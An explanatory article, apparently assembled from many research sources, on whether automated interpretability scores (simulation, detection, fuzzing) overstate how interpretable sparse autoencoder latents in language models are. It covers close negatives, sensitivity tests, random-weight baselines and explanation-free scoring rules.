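# Whether automated interpretability scores overstate how interpretable sparse autoencoder latents are

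## How does a language model explain and score an SAE latent?

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. Researchers turned to these methods because modern models have too many parts for people to inspect. They also score each description so they can discard the bad ones. Much of this work now concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal state into many thousands of simpler signals. Researchers use the scores to compare SAEs, and sometimes as evidence that SAEs make language models understandable. The reliability of the scores for these purposes depends on how researchers produce them.

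### What an SAE produces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called its activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, and a neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) calls such neurons "polysemantic". They probably arise because models represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons.

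An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, and its purpose is to undo that packing. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, it takes the activation vector x for a token and computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

Here M and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE is trained to keep its reconstruction x̂ close to x and the sum of the entries of c small, so most entries end up at zero. Each entry of c is a latent (many papers call it a feature). A latent "fires" on a token when it is above zero.

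An SAE's hidden layer is wide. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The larger SAEs have about 131,000 latents at each of the model's 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in total. On average, only 30 to 66 latents per layer fire on a given token. Training does not label the latents, and a person who spent five minutes labeling each one would need more than 450,000 hours.

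### OpenAI's 2023 method: explain, simulate, correlate

Most later work adapts a procedure developed before SAEs became popular. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI designed it for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small model even then, and used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023).

The OpenAI team first ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which built on the method, gives the amount of text as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron being explained, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. They set negative values to zero, rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and gave GPT-4 the excerpts as a list of tokens with a number beside each.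 GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

Next came simulation. GPT-4 received the explanation and some fresh excerpts, without the true activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and truth, pooled over all tokens of all the excerpts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

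In this formula, a_st is the true activation on token t of excerpt s, â_st is the predicted activation, and the bars denote averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predicted activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all half the true value still score 1.

Scores depend a good deal on which excerpts are used for scoring. The usual set, called "top-and-random", has five excerpts on which the neuron is strongly active and five drawn at random. Cunningham and colleagues, who applied the method to SAE latents, explain that ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens, so a purely random sample of that size would probably include no strong activations for any but the most common latents. However, the mixed set over-represents strong activations, and scores on random excerpts alone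 are markedly lower.

The original results are dated, but they set expectations. When OpenAI announced the work, it reported more than 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, about a third of one percent of the 307,200 neurons. It also reported that "the vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed the published scores for a sample of 400 neurons and got a mean of 0.160. Scores also fell in deeper layers and in larger subject models, according to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) summary in *Automated Interpretability*.

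OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron may do something no short sentence can capture. An explanation also describes a correlation in text, so it could fail badly on other kinds of text, and it leaves out the neuron's effect on the model's output. OpenAI tested that effect more directly with ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes, but this took too much compute for routine use. The correlation score seemed a reasonable substitute, but a later audit cast doubt on it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others, and whether it plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. According to Paulo and colleagues, the audit showed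 that the scores are a poor guide to how well an explanation predicts the effect of intervening on the neuron.

SAE latents scored higher than neurons on the same measure, which is a large part of why the method became popular. Their absolute scores were still modest. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation for the latent that scored 0.55 was "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the explanation for the one that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object".

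### From predicting numbers to answering yes or no

Simulation is biased toward overly broad explanations, a problem the OpenAI team had already run into with a neuron for the phrase "don't stop". Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the explanation just says "the word 'stop'". A simulator will mark every "stop", which catches all the true activations and still correlates well with them because the test text contains few other uses of the word. Simulation therefore mostly rewards recall, which is high when an explanation picks out most of the text on which the latent fires, rather than precision, which is high when it picks out little else. EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind the next pipeline, made this point and drew this distinction in July 2024.

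Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, therefore treat an explanation as a binary classifier that should let the scorer predict whether the latent fires on a given snippet of text. They argue that because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, most of the variation in its activation is the difference between zero and non-zero. A predictor that guessed the latent's average non-zero value whenever it expected firing, and zero everywhere else, would already capture most of that variation. They conclude that an explanation should mainly distinguish activating from non-activating text, and that simulation neglects this. The usual simulation test does include five random excerpts, which could in principle cover non-activating text. But Cunningham and colleagues, at least, kept only random excerpts in which the activation varied, so their test never included an excerpt where the latent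 was inactive throughout.

The pipeline has three stages. First, the researchers run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE and store where each latent fires. For each latent, they then give the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens between double angle brackets and their strengths listed underneath. They draw these examples from across the latent's activation range, not only from the top, and this choice affects the scores. Finally, they give a scorer model the explanation and a set of test snippets. In the main experiments, the set has 100 activating snippets, ten from each activation decile (a tenth of the activating examples, ordered by strength), and 100 non-activating ones.

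In detection, the scorer receives five unmarked snippets at a time, in shuffled order, and outputs 1 for each that fits the explanation and 0 for each that doesn't. It doesn't have to identify which token activates the latent.

In fuzzing, every snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer outputs 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. In correctly marked items, the marked tokens are ones on which the latent fires. For the incorrectly marked items, EleutherAI's first version used activating snippets but marked tokens on which the latent did not fire, and its scorer mostly failed to detect the errors. The pipelines that Chen examined instead marked tokens in non-activating snippets, which should make the test easier because the surrounding text is usually unrelated to the explanation too.

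Both tests yield a share of right answers, but a raw share misleads when one kind of item is more common. In EleutherAI's first detection test, each latent had 50 activating and 20 non-activating snippets, and a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. The remedy is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating items right} + \text{share of non-activating items right}\right)$$

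Always answering yes gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and so does guessing at random. Balanced and ordinary accuracy are the same when there are equal numbers of each kind of example, as in the 2025 experiments. The median latent in the large Gemma SAEs scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When explanations were assigned to latents at random, the median was 0.51 on both.

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that need no yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation, compared with a dummy one, helps a language model predict the words of activating snippets more than those of non-activating ones. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and the snippets into vectors and checks whether the activating snippets lie closer to the explanation. (They proposed intervention scoring too, which concerns a latent's effect on the model's output.)

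Low cost was a large part of the appeal. The paper estimates that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 snippets each, with Llama 70B as scorer, would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. The cheaper form of simulation would cost $3,600. It gets the predictions for a whole excerpt at once, but it needs token probabilities that the providers of leading closed models do not release. Predicting token by token works with any model but would cost $18,700, or $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Embedding scoring would cost about $50.

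Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but their scores don't always agree with it. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, and detection only 0.44. The gap can be large for individual latents. One whose explanation concerned web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to recognise a marked link, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the link would activate the latent.

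### A worked example

A hypothetical latent fires on the word "and" when it joins two ingredients in a recipe. A good explanation would be "the word 'and' between ingredients in a recipe". In this example, the explainer instead writes "the word 'and', often in the names of companies", which has the right token but the wrong context. The table gives plausible answers from a scorer on six snippets.

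| Snippet | Latent fires? | Detection, good explanation | Detection, wrong context | Word marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing, wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisk the eggs and sugar until pale. | yes | yes | no | and | yes |
| Season with salt and pepper to taste. | yes | yes | no | and | yes |
| Fry the onion and garlic in butter. | yes | yes | no | and | yes |
| Hale and Burton opened an office in Leeds. | no | no | yes | opened | no |
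| Rain and wind will reach the coast tonight. | no | no | no | coast | no |
| The museum garden opens at nine. | no | no | no | garden | no |

In detection, the scorer classifies all six snippets correctly with the good explanation, so the balanced accuracy is 1. With the wrong-context explanation, it correctly classifies none of the three activating snippets and two of the three others, so the score is ½(0 + 0.67), or about 0.33. Because "and" appears in all sorts of text, the scorer has to rely on the subject matter, which the explanation gets wrong.

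In fuzzing, the scorer accepts all three recipe snippets because the mark is on "and", the explanation mentions "and", and the word "often" allows exceptions. It rejects the other snippets because their marks are on words unrelated to the explanation. The balanced accuracy is 1. A stricter scorer might reject a recipe snippet, which would lower the score, but nothing in these items requires it to consider the context. The explanation "the word 'and'", with no context, would also score 1 on fuzzing, but it would score 0.67 on detection because the scorer would wrongly accept the snippets about the company and the weather.

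This happens with real latents too. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma latent that the explainer interpreted as firing on linking verbs that introduce further details about a subject, usually in formal or descriptive prose. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. They recommend using both scores for this reason. Detection can also miss errors, however. If the invented latent had fired on a rare word, the random non-activating snippets would hardly ever have contained that word, and an explanation that left out the context would have passed both tests.

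### Three things a high score might mean

People who cite a high score may have any of three claims in mind, and "overstate" means something different for each.

The weakest claim is that the explanation predicts the test items. A score overstates this if the scorer could get the same items right without the explanation, for instance from a pattern in how researchers built them.

A stronger claim is that the latent is understandable over its whole range, so that someone who has read the explanation knows what both weak and strong activations are about. A score can be accurate for the items tested and still overstate how understandable the latent is, if those items cover only the part of the range where the explanation works. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a latent with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a latent with one if the explanation lists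 all five. Such a latent may count as understandable, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the SAE to separate concepts.

The strongest claim is that the latent reflects something the language model learned. A latent may track a regularity in the text, such as a common word, whether or not the model has learned to use it. A score overstates the evidence for this claim if latents from an untrained model would score about as high.

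## Do top-activating examples make latents look simpler than they are?

Researchers usually examine a latent through the text snippets that activate it most strongly. These snippets are easy to find and tend to share an obvious theme, but they are a small fraction of the text that activates the latent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied OpenAI's method to SAEs, they showed GPT-4 five of the 20 strongest fragments out of 50,000, and five more strong ones made up half of the test. If the latent's weaker activations follow a looser or different pattern, an explanation produced this way can score well and still be wrong about most of the text that activates the latent.

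A latent's weak activations sometimes differ from its strongest ones. In a mild case, one of Cunningham and colleagues' latents fires mostly on apostrophes, but its weaker activations include other punctuation. GPT-4 explained another latent, which scored 0.57, as firing on the number 5, and also moderately or weakly on personal names and some nouns. Anyone who looked only at the strongest activations would miss the names. EleutherAI reported in 2024 that weak activations tend to be less related to the concept a latent seems to represent, especially in SAEs with fewer latents.

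### Early warnings

Concern about top-activating examples is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, could suggest one simple concept even though the neuron encoded something more complicated. Top-activating sentences from another dataset could suggest a different concept for the same neuron.

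The 2023 Alignment Forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* was an early attempt to score SAE latents, and its results depended on which text fragments the test used. It compared latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with single neurons. The latents scored no better than the neurons when the test mixed strongly activating fragments with random ones, but they scored higher when it used only the strong fragments or only the random ones.

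The mixture had flattered the neurons. Some of them stay high throughout any fragment that consists largely of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" lets the scorer work out which fragments are high and which are low, and the correlation rewards this even if the explanation accounts for none of the variation inside a fragment. An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose half the tokens come from strong fragments with an average activation of 8 and half from random fragments with an average of 1, and that within each half the activations have a standard deviation of 2. A scorer that predicts 8 for every token in the strong fragments and 1 for every other token gets

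$$r = \frac{3.5}{\sqrt{3.5^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.87$$

where 3.5 is half the gap between the two averages. It has no idea which tokens within a fragment matter.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring on random fragments alone. Scores fell, but SAE latents still scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, most clearly in the early layers. The team also argued that this check is unfair to SAE latents because they fire less often than the alternatives, so a small random sample contains fewer of their activations. The early evidence supports ranking SAE latents above neurons better than it supports any particular score.

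### Explanations from the top and from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues later tested how much the choice of examples matters by writing explanations for more than 500 latents from differently chosen activating examples. They tested all the explanations the same way, drawing equally on all ten activation deciles, as in their main experiments. The table gives median scores for a large Gemma 2 9B SAE. Guessing also gives 0.5 on embedding scoring.

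| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

These gaps are small, and the strongest examples even gave the best result on embedding scoring. But there is a trade-off that is not visible in the medians. Explanations written from the strongest examples were more concise and specific, and better at rejecting non-activating text, but they had lower recall. Recall fell towards the weaker deciles for every kind of explanation, and it fell fastest for these. A test that used only the strongest snippets would have missed this loss. Paulo and colleagues see this as a fault of common practice, which draws both the explanation and much of the test from the strongest examples.

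One of their latents shows how an explanation based only on the strongest examples can mislead. From those examples, the explainer concluded that the latent represents the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, whether in chemistry or computing. From examples across the whole range, it produced a messier explanation that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This second explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the first scored 0.80 and 0.74. The latent seems to respond partly to the letters "buff", though the strongest examples made it look like an abstract idea.

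The strongest examples can also produce the better explanation. For another latent, they led to an explanation about food, often about leftovers or about eating, serving or storing food, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Examples from the whole range led to a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. For this latent, the strongest examples were a fair guide to the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range improves the typical explanation a little, but it can also make a real pattern harder to find.

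### Easy negatives

Sampling activating examples across a range of activation strengths fixes only half of the test. The other half is snippets that don't activate the latent, and researchers usually draw these at random, which makes them easy to reject.

Consider an illustration with invented numbers. A latent fires on 0.01% of contexts. Its explanation leads the scorer to accept 90% of the activating contexts and, wrongly, 5% of the others. The balanced accuracy is ½(0.90 + 0.95) = 0.925, which would put the latent among the best. Now apply the same explanation to a million contexts of natural text. The latent fires on 100 of them, and the scorer finds 90. It also flags 5% of the remaining 999,900, which is 49,995 false alarms. The share of flagged contexts that are right is

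$$\frac{90}{90 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0018$$

or about 0.2%. For half of the flagged contexts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000. A test with 100 non-activating snippets cannot detect a rate that low. Even an explanation with a false-alarm rate of 3% would get through 100 snippets without a single error about one time in twenty.

An explanation that produces many false alarms, some of which will be the scorer's mistakes, can still give a rough idea of a latent's subject. It is much less useful for predicting when the latent will fire.

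Testing against random snippets also fails to catch explanations that name a rare token but leave out its context. Paulo and colleagues say this is a problem for most latents, because they fire on less than 0.1% of text. EleutherAI had already called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" and expected the problem to grow as larger SAEs produce more specific latents. Its researchers also had a language model write ten texts from each of 300 explanations. A significant fraction of the explanations led to texts that did not activate the latent. The researchers suspected that some of these explanations left out essential context, though the model may also have failed to write texts that fit the explanations.

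### Close negatives

The obvious remedy is to use close negatives, which are non-activating snippets chosen because they resemble the activating ones. EleutherAI looked for them among snippets on which a similar latent fires, but its first version mishandled cases where both latents fire. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead selected sentences by their similarity to activating ones. They report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to miss cases where a latent has several meanings, and that close negatives expose these biases. Their explainer builds each explanation from separate components and revises it repeatedly, which improved explanation quality.

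Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a direct comparison of random and close negatives, in an appendix to a study of a different problem. They trained SAEs on eight models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B, and took 100 active latents at random from each. One language model wrote the explanations, from examples that covered the whole range of activation. Another estimated how likely each test snippet was to activate the latent. The close negatives were snippets on which the latent was silent but a latent with a similar decoder direction fired. (The decoder direction is the vector that a latent adds to the SAE's reconstruction.)

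Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that the scorer gives a randomly chosen activating snippet a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average for each model's latents was between 0.72 and 0.83 with random negatives, and between 0.64 and 0.71 with close negatives. When the two language models swapped roles, the ranges were 0.70 to 0.79 and 0.64 to 0.71, respectively. The explanations were still informative, but a good part of their advantage over guessing had come from the random negatives being easy to rule out.

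Close negatives also eliminated a difference between models. Gemma 2 9B's latents averaged 0.83 and GPT-2's 0.75 against random snippets, but both averaged 0.68 against close negatives. A comparison between SAEs may therefore depend on which negatives the researchers used. Delisle and Tan trained small SAEs, with at most about 16,000 latents for these models, on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the exact figures may not apply to the large SAEs that most researchers download.

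### Latents that miss similar text

An explanation can lead to a wrong answer on a close negative without being too broad. It may describe the activating text as well as any sentence could, while the latent fails to fire on other text of the same kind. Rewriting the explanation can't help if the latent fires on some mentions of watermelon but not others for no visible reason.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures a latent's sensitivity, which is the share of new texts resembling its activating examples on which it fires. The ordinary detection test barely measures sensitivity, because its activating snippets are by design all ones on which the latent fired, and its random snippets seldom include text resembling these on which the latent should have fired but didn't.

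For each latent, they collected the ten strongest activating examples and five others drawn with a preference for strong activation. Each example consisted of the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They gave the examples to GPT-4.1 mini, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent. They left explanations out of the prompt so that a bad one could not affect the result. When they had tried including an explanation, the new texts activated the latents less often, which they attributed to overly general explanations, based on the samples they inspected.

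The latents came from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents. Most of those tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) at 0.2 or less. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24. Some latents had high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most of these looked interpretable on inspection, so Tian and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise in the automated scoring.

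Tian and colleagues checked whether generated texts had failed to activate their latents because GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations. They asked people to compare single texts with a latent's activating examples, without telling them where the texts came from. Annotators rated 79% of the 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated only one of the failed texts as unrelated. All of the latents in this check had scores of at least 0.9, so it covers the cases where low sensitivity is most surprising. The sample is small, but the results make poor imitation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

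The 6% is harder to generalise because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. Among those they kept, a minority had poor sensitivity. They dropped latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. The second filter was necessary because latents that depend on distant context would otherwise have looked insensitive. But that filter may favour simple latents, as they acknowledge, and nobody knows how the excluded four fifths would have scored.

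Average sensitivity declined as the number of latents grew, both in the Gemma SAEs, which ranged from 65,000 to a million latents, and across seven types of SAE. Explanation scores, however, can rise with width. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, median fuzzing accuracy was 0.73 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.76 for one with 131,000. Researchers who choose an SAE by its explanation score may therefore end up with latents that miss more of what they seem to represent. One known cause of such gaps is "feature absorption", in which a general latent, such as one for mathematics, doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead.

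### Counterexamples to "reasoning" latents

Some latents fire on text that doesn't fit their description and don't fire on text that does. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for both failures in latents that appear to represent reasoning. Earlier researchers had identified such latents by picking those that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues did the same in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in each.

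In their first, crude test, they found the words and short phrases that activated each latent most, and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents in each combination became measurably more active, but a small statistical effect from any one of several ways of inserting the words was enough to count. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 of each 100 latents showed a large effect.

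Ma and colleagues then gave the latents that passed a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro used each latent's strongest examples to propose what the latent detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that matched the proposed pattern, which counted if it pushed the latent above half of its maximum on the original examples. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted if activation dropped below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases like "We are given".

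This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these latents, but weaker evidence about explanation scores. Ma and colleagues selected the latents by contrast, not because an explanation of them had scored well. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment on each latent. The standard was also severe, since an adversary with ten rounds to search could probably find a few failures for many latents that people consider useful. Many of the rejected latents can be described plainly as detectors of particular turns of phrase, and a scorer might do well with that description. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the models represent reasoning across many latents, which tests of single latents would not detect.

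## Can a latent score well when there is nothing meaningful to find?

Counterexamples can discredit single latents, while null baselines test whether the scoring method can distinguish good latents from worthless ones. A null baseline is a comparison in which there should be nothing meaningful to find. Researchers remove the model's training, part of the SAE's training, or the explanation, and check whether scores fall. If scores stay high, they are poor evidence for whatever was removed.

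### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on versions of them with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions at each size. The first was the model before its first training step. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

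They also built a control in which no explanation should work. They kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, so no word had a consistent embedding.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap was narrower in larger ones. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference in the two models where the team tried it. The team also built a deliberately crude SAE for the one-billion-parameter model, with few latents and only four allowed to fire at once. It reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but its explanations scored about as well as theirs.

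It may seem odd that a random model has explainable latents at all. But random weights don't destroy the structure of the text. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz + ε, where z records which of many rare features are present, D gives each feature a direction, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

A linear layer changes the directions of the features, but their coefficients z stay the same and so remain sparse, which means an SAE may still be able to find the features. Real layers aren't purely linear, and in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments a random two-layer network seemed to make word vectors sparser. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the sparsity of text or add to it.

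The latents of random models do differ from those of trained ones, in a way that the average score hides. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation, in its strongest examples, that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Their latents scored worse the more tokens they responded to. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations.

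The examples fit this pattern. Heap and colleagues show nine latents from the random versions of the largest model, and the top examples of each have a single active token, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that this explains the similar scores, because latents that fire on one token are the easiest to explain. Another commenter expected the latents of random networks to be much worse and blamed the evaluation methods for the similar scores.

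The commenters are probably right about the latents, although the explainer sometimes missed the simple explanation. It described a latent that fired on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", as responding to people or entities with authority over something. A latent for the word "papers" is understandable, so a high score for it need not overstate how interpretable it is. But the score still isn't evidence of what the model learned, since an untrained model has such latents too.

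Trained models also have many latents of this kind. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found in *Tokenized SAEs* that many latents in a widely used GPT-2 SAE mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million latents in five models, found that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer. A high average score in early layers is therefore especially weak evidence of learning.

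Two earlier comparisons separated trained from random models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues shuffled the weights of a one-layer model and trained an SAE on it. They found many single-token latents, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code and that they could not sensibly interpret. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also distinguished the two one-layer models well, which is consistent with their own finding that the gap is wider in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or tied to single input tokens, so a random model's activations may inherit less of this structure from the input.

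Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and one explainer, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random model contains. Their result is about average scores, and a high average is weak evidence that an SAE's latents reflect learning. A well-explained latent that responds to many different words is stronger evidence.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both, but this team used separate matrices, so they could freeze either one.

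They trained three restricted versions. With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random direction in the model's activations, and only its threshold and the decoder can learn. With a "soft-frozen" decoder, the encoder learns, and each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at least 0.8.

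The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. GPT-4o mini explained 200 random latents from each SAE, using up to 15 of the strongest examples. It then classified 50 snippets that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random snippets that did not. Mean accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen version (the paper gives both figures). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

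That conclusion may be right, but this comparison is weak support for it, because the soft-frozen SAE learns a great deal. The explanation score depends on when a latent fires, which is mainly up to the encoder, and the encoder was free. The decoder was not very random either. A direction w at the limit of the constraint can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

where u is the random starting direction and v is any direction at right angles to it. The coefficient of v is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If v points at something the model represents, w has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

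Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any latent. The decoder therefore can't match an arbitrary direction closely, but it can still easily reach a similarity of 0.6. They also tighten the limit to 0.95, which cuts the learned component to about 0.31, and two other measures of SAE quality fall only slightly. But they do not report explanation scores at the tighter limits.

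The frozen encoder is a more direct test because it fixes most of what determines when a latent fires. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so the explanation score dropped when the activation patterns were random, although 30% is surprisingly high for random directions. Those directions were still applied to a trained model's activations, so some may have matched real structure by chance.

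The small gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is also less reliable because the explanation scores came from a single run, whereas the team repeated its other main measurements with three random seeds. The test used random negatives, which may have hidden a larger gap.

Korznikov and colleagues inspected some latents themselves and found coherent themes even in the restricted SAEs. One theme was future events and deadlines, and another was words for kindness and other good qualities. They chose these examples from the top-scoring latents, so the examples show that such latents exist but not that they are typical.

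A separate experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features that produced them, although it involved no explanations. The team generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they trained accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

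### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen kept the model and the SAE unchanged but removed the explanation. An explanation-free rule answers the test items based on how researchers constructed them, without using the explanation or the text. If such a rule scores as well as a language model, the language model's score alone is not evidence that the explanation is good.

The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random latents from a GPT-2 small SAE, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. Each run had about 20 activating snippets and five non-activating ones. Neuronpedia had cut the snippets to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak was on the middle (ninth) token in 91.3% of the activating snippets.

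A scorer could usually identify activating snippets by checking whether the centre token was marked. In activating snippets, the pipeline marked every token with at least 30% of the snippet's maximum activation, which nearly always included the centre. In non-activating snippets, it chose positions at random but reset the random number generator each time, so the marks kept landing in the same places and almost never on the centre. The rule "yes if the centre token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

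The amount by which marks can give away the answer has a simple limit. Let P₊ be the share of activating items to which a rule answers yes, and P₋ the share of non-activating items to which it answers yes. For any rule that uses only the marks,

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_+ + 1 - P_-) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + P_+ - P_-) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

BA is balanced accuracy, and TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating items. TV is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common on both kinds of item, and 1 if no pattern occurs on both. A rule that uses only the marks can therefore beat chance only to the extent that the marks differ between the two kinds. If 96% of activating items and no others had a marked centre, such a rule could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.98. If the marks followed the same distribution on both, every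 such rule would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5.

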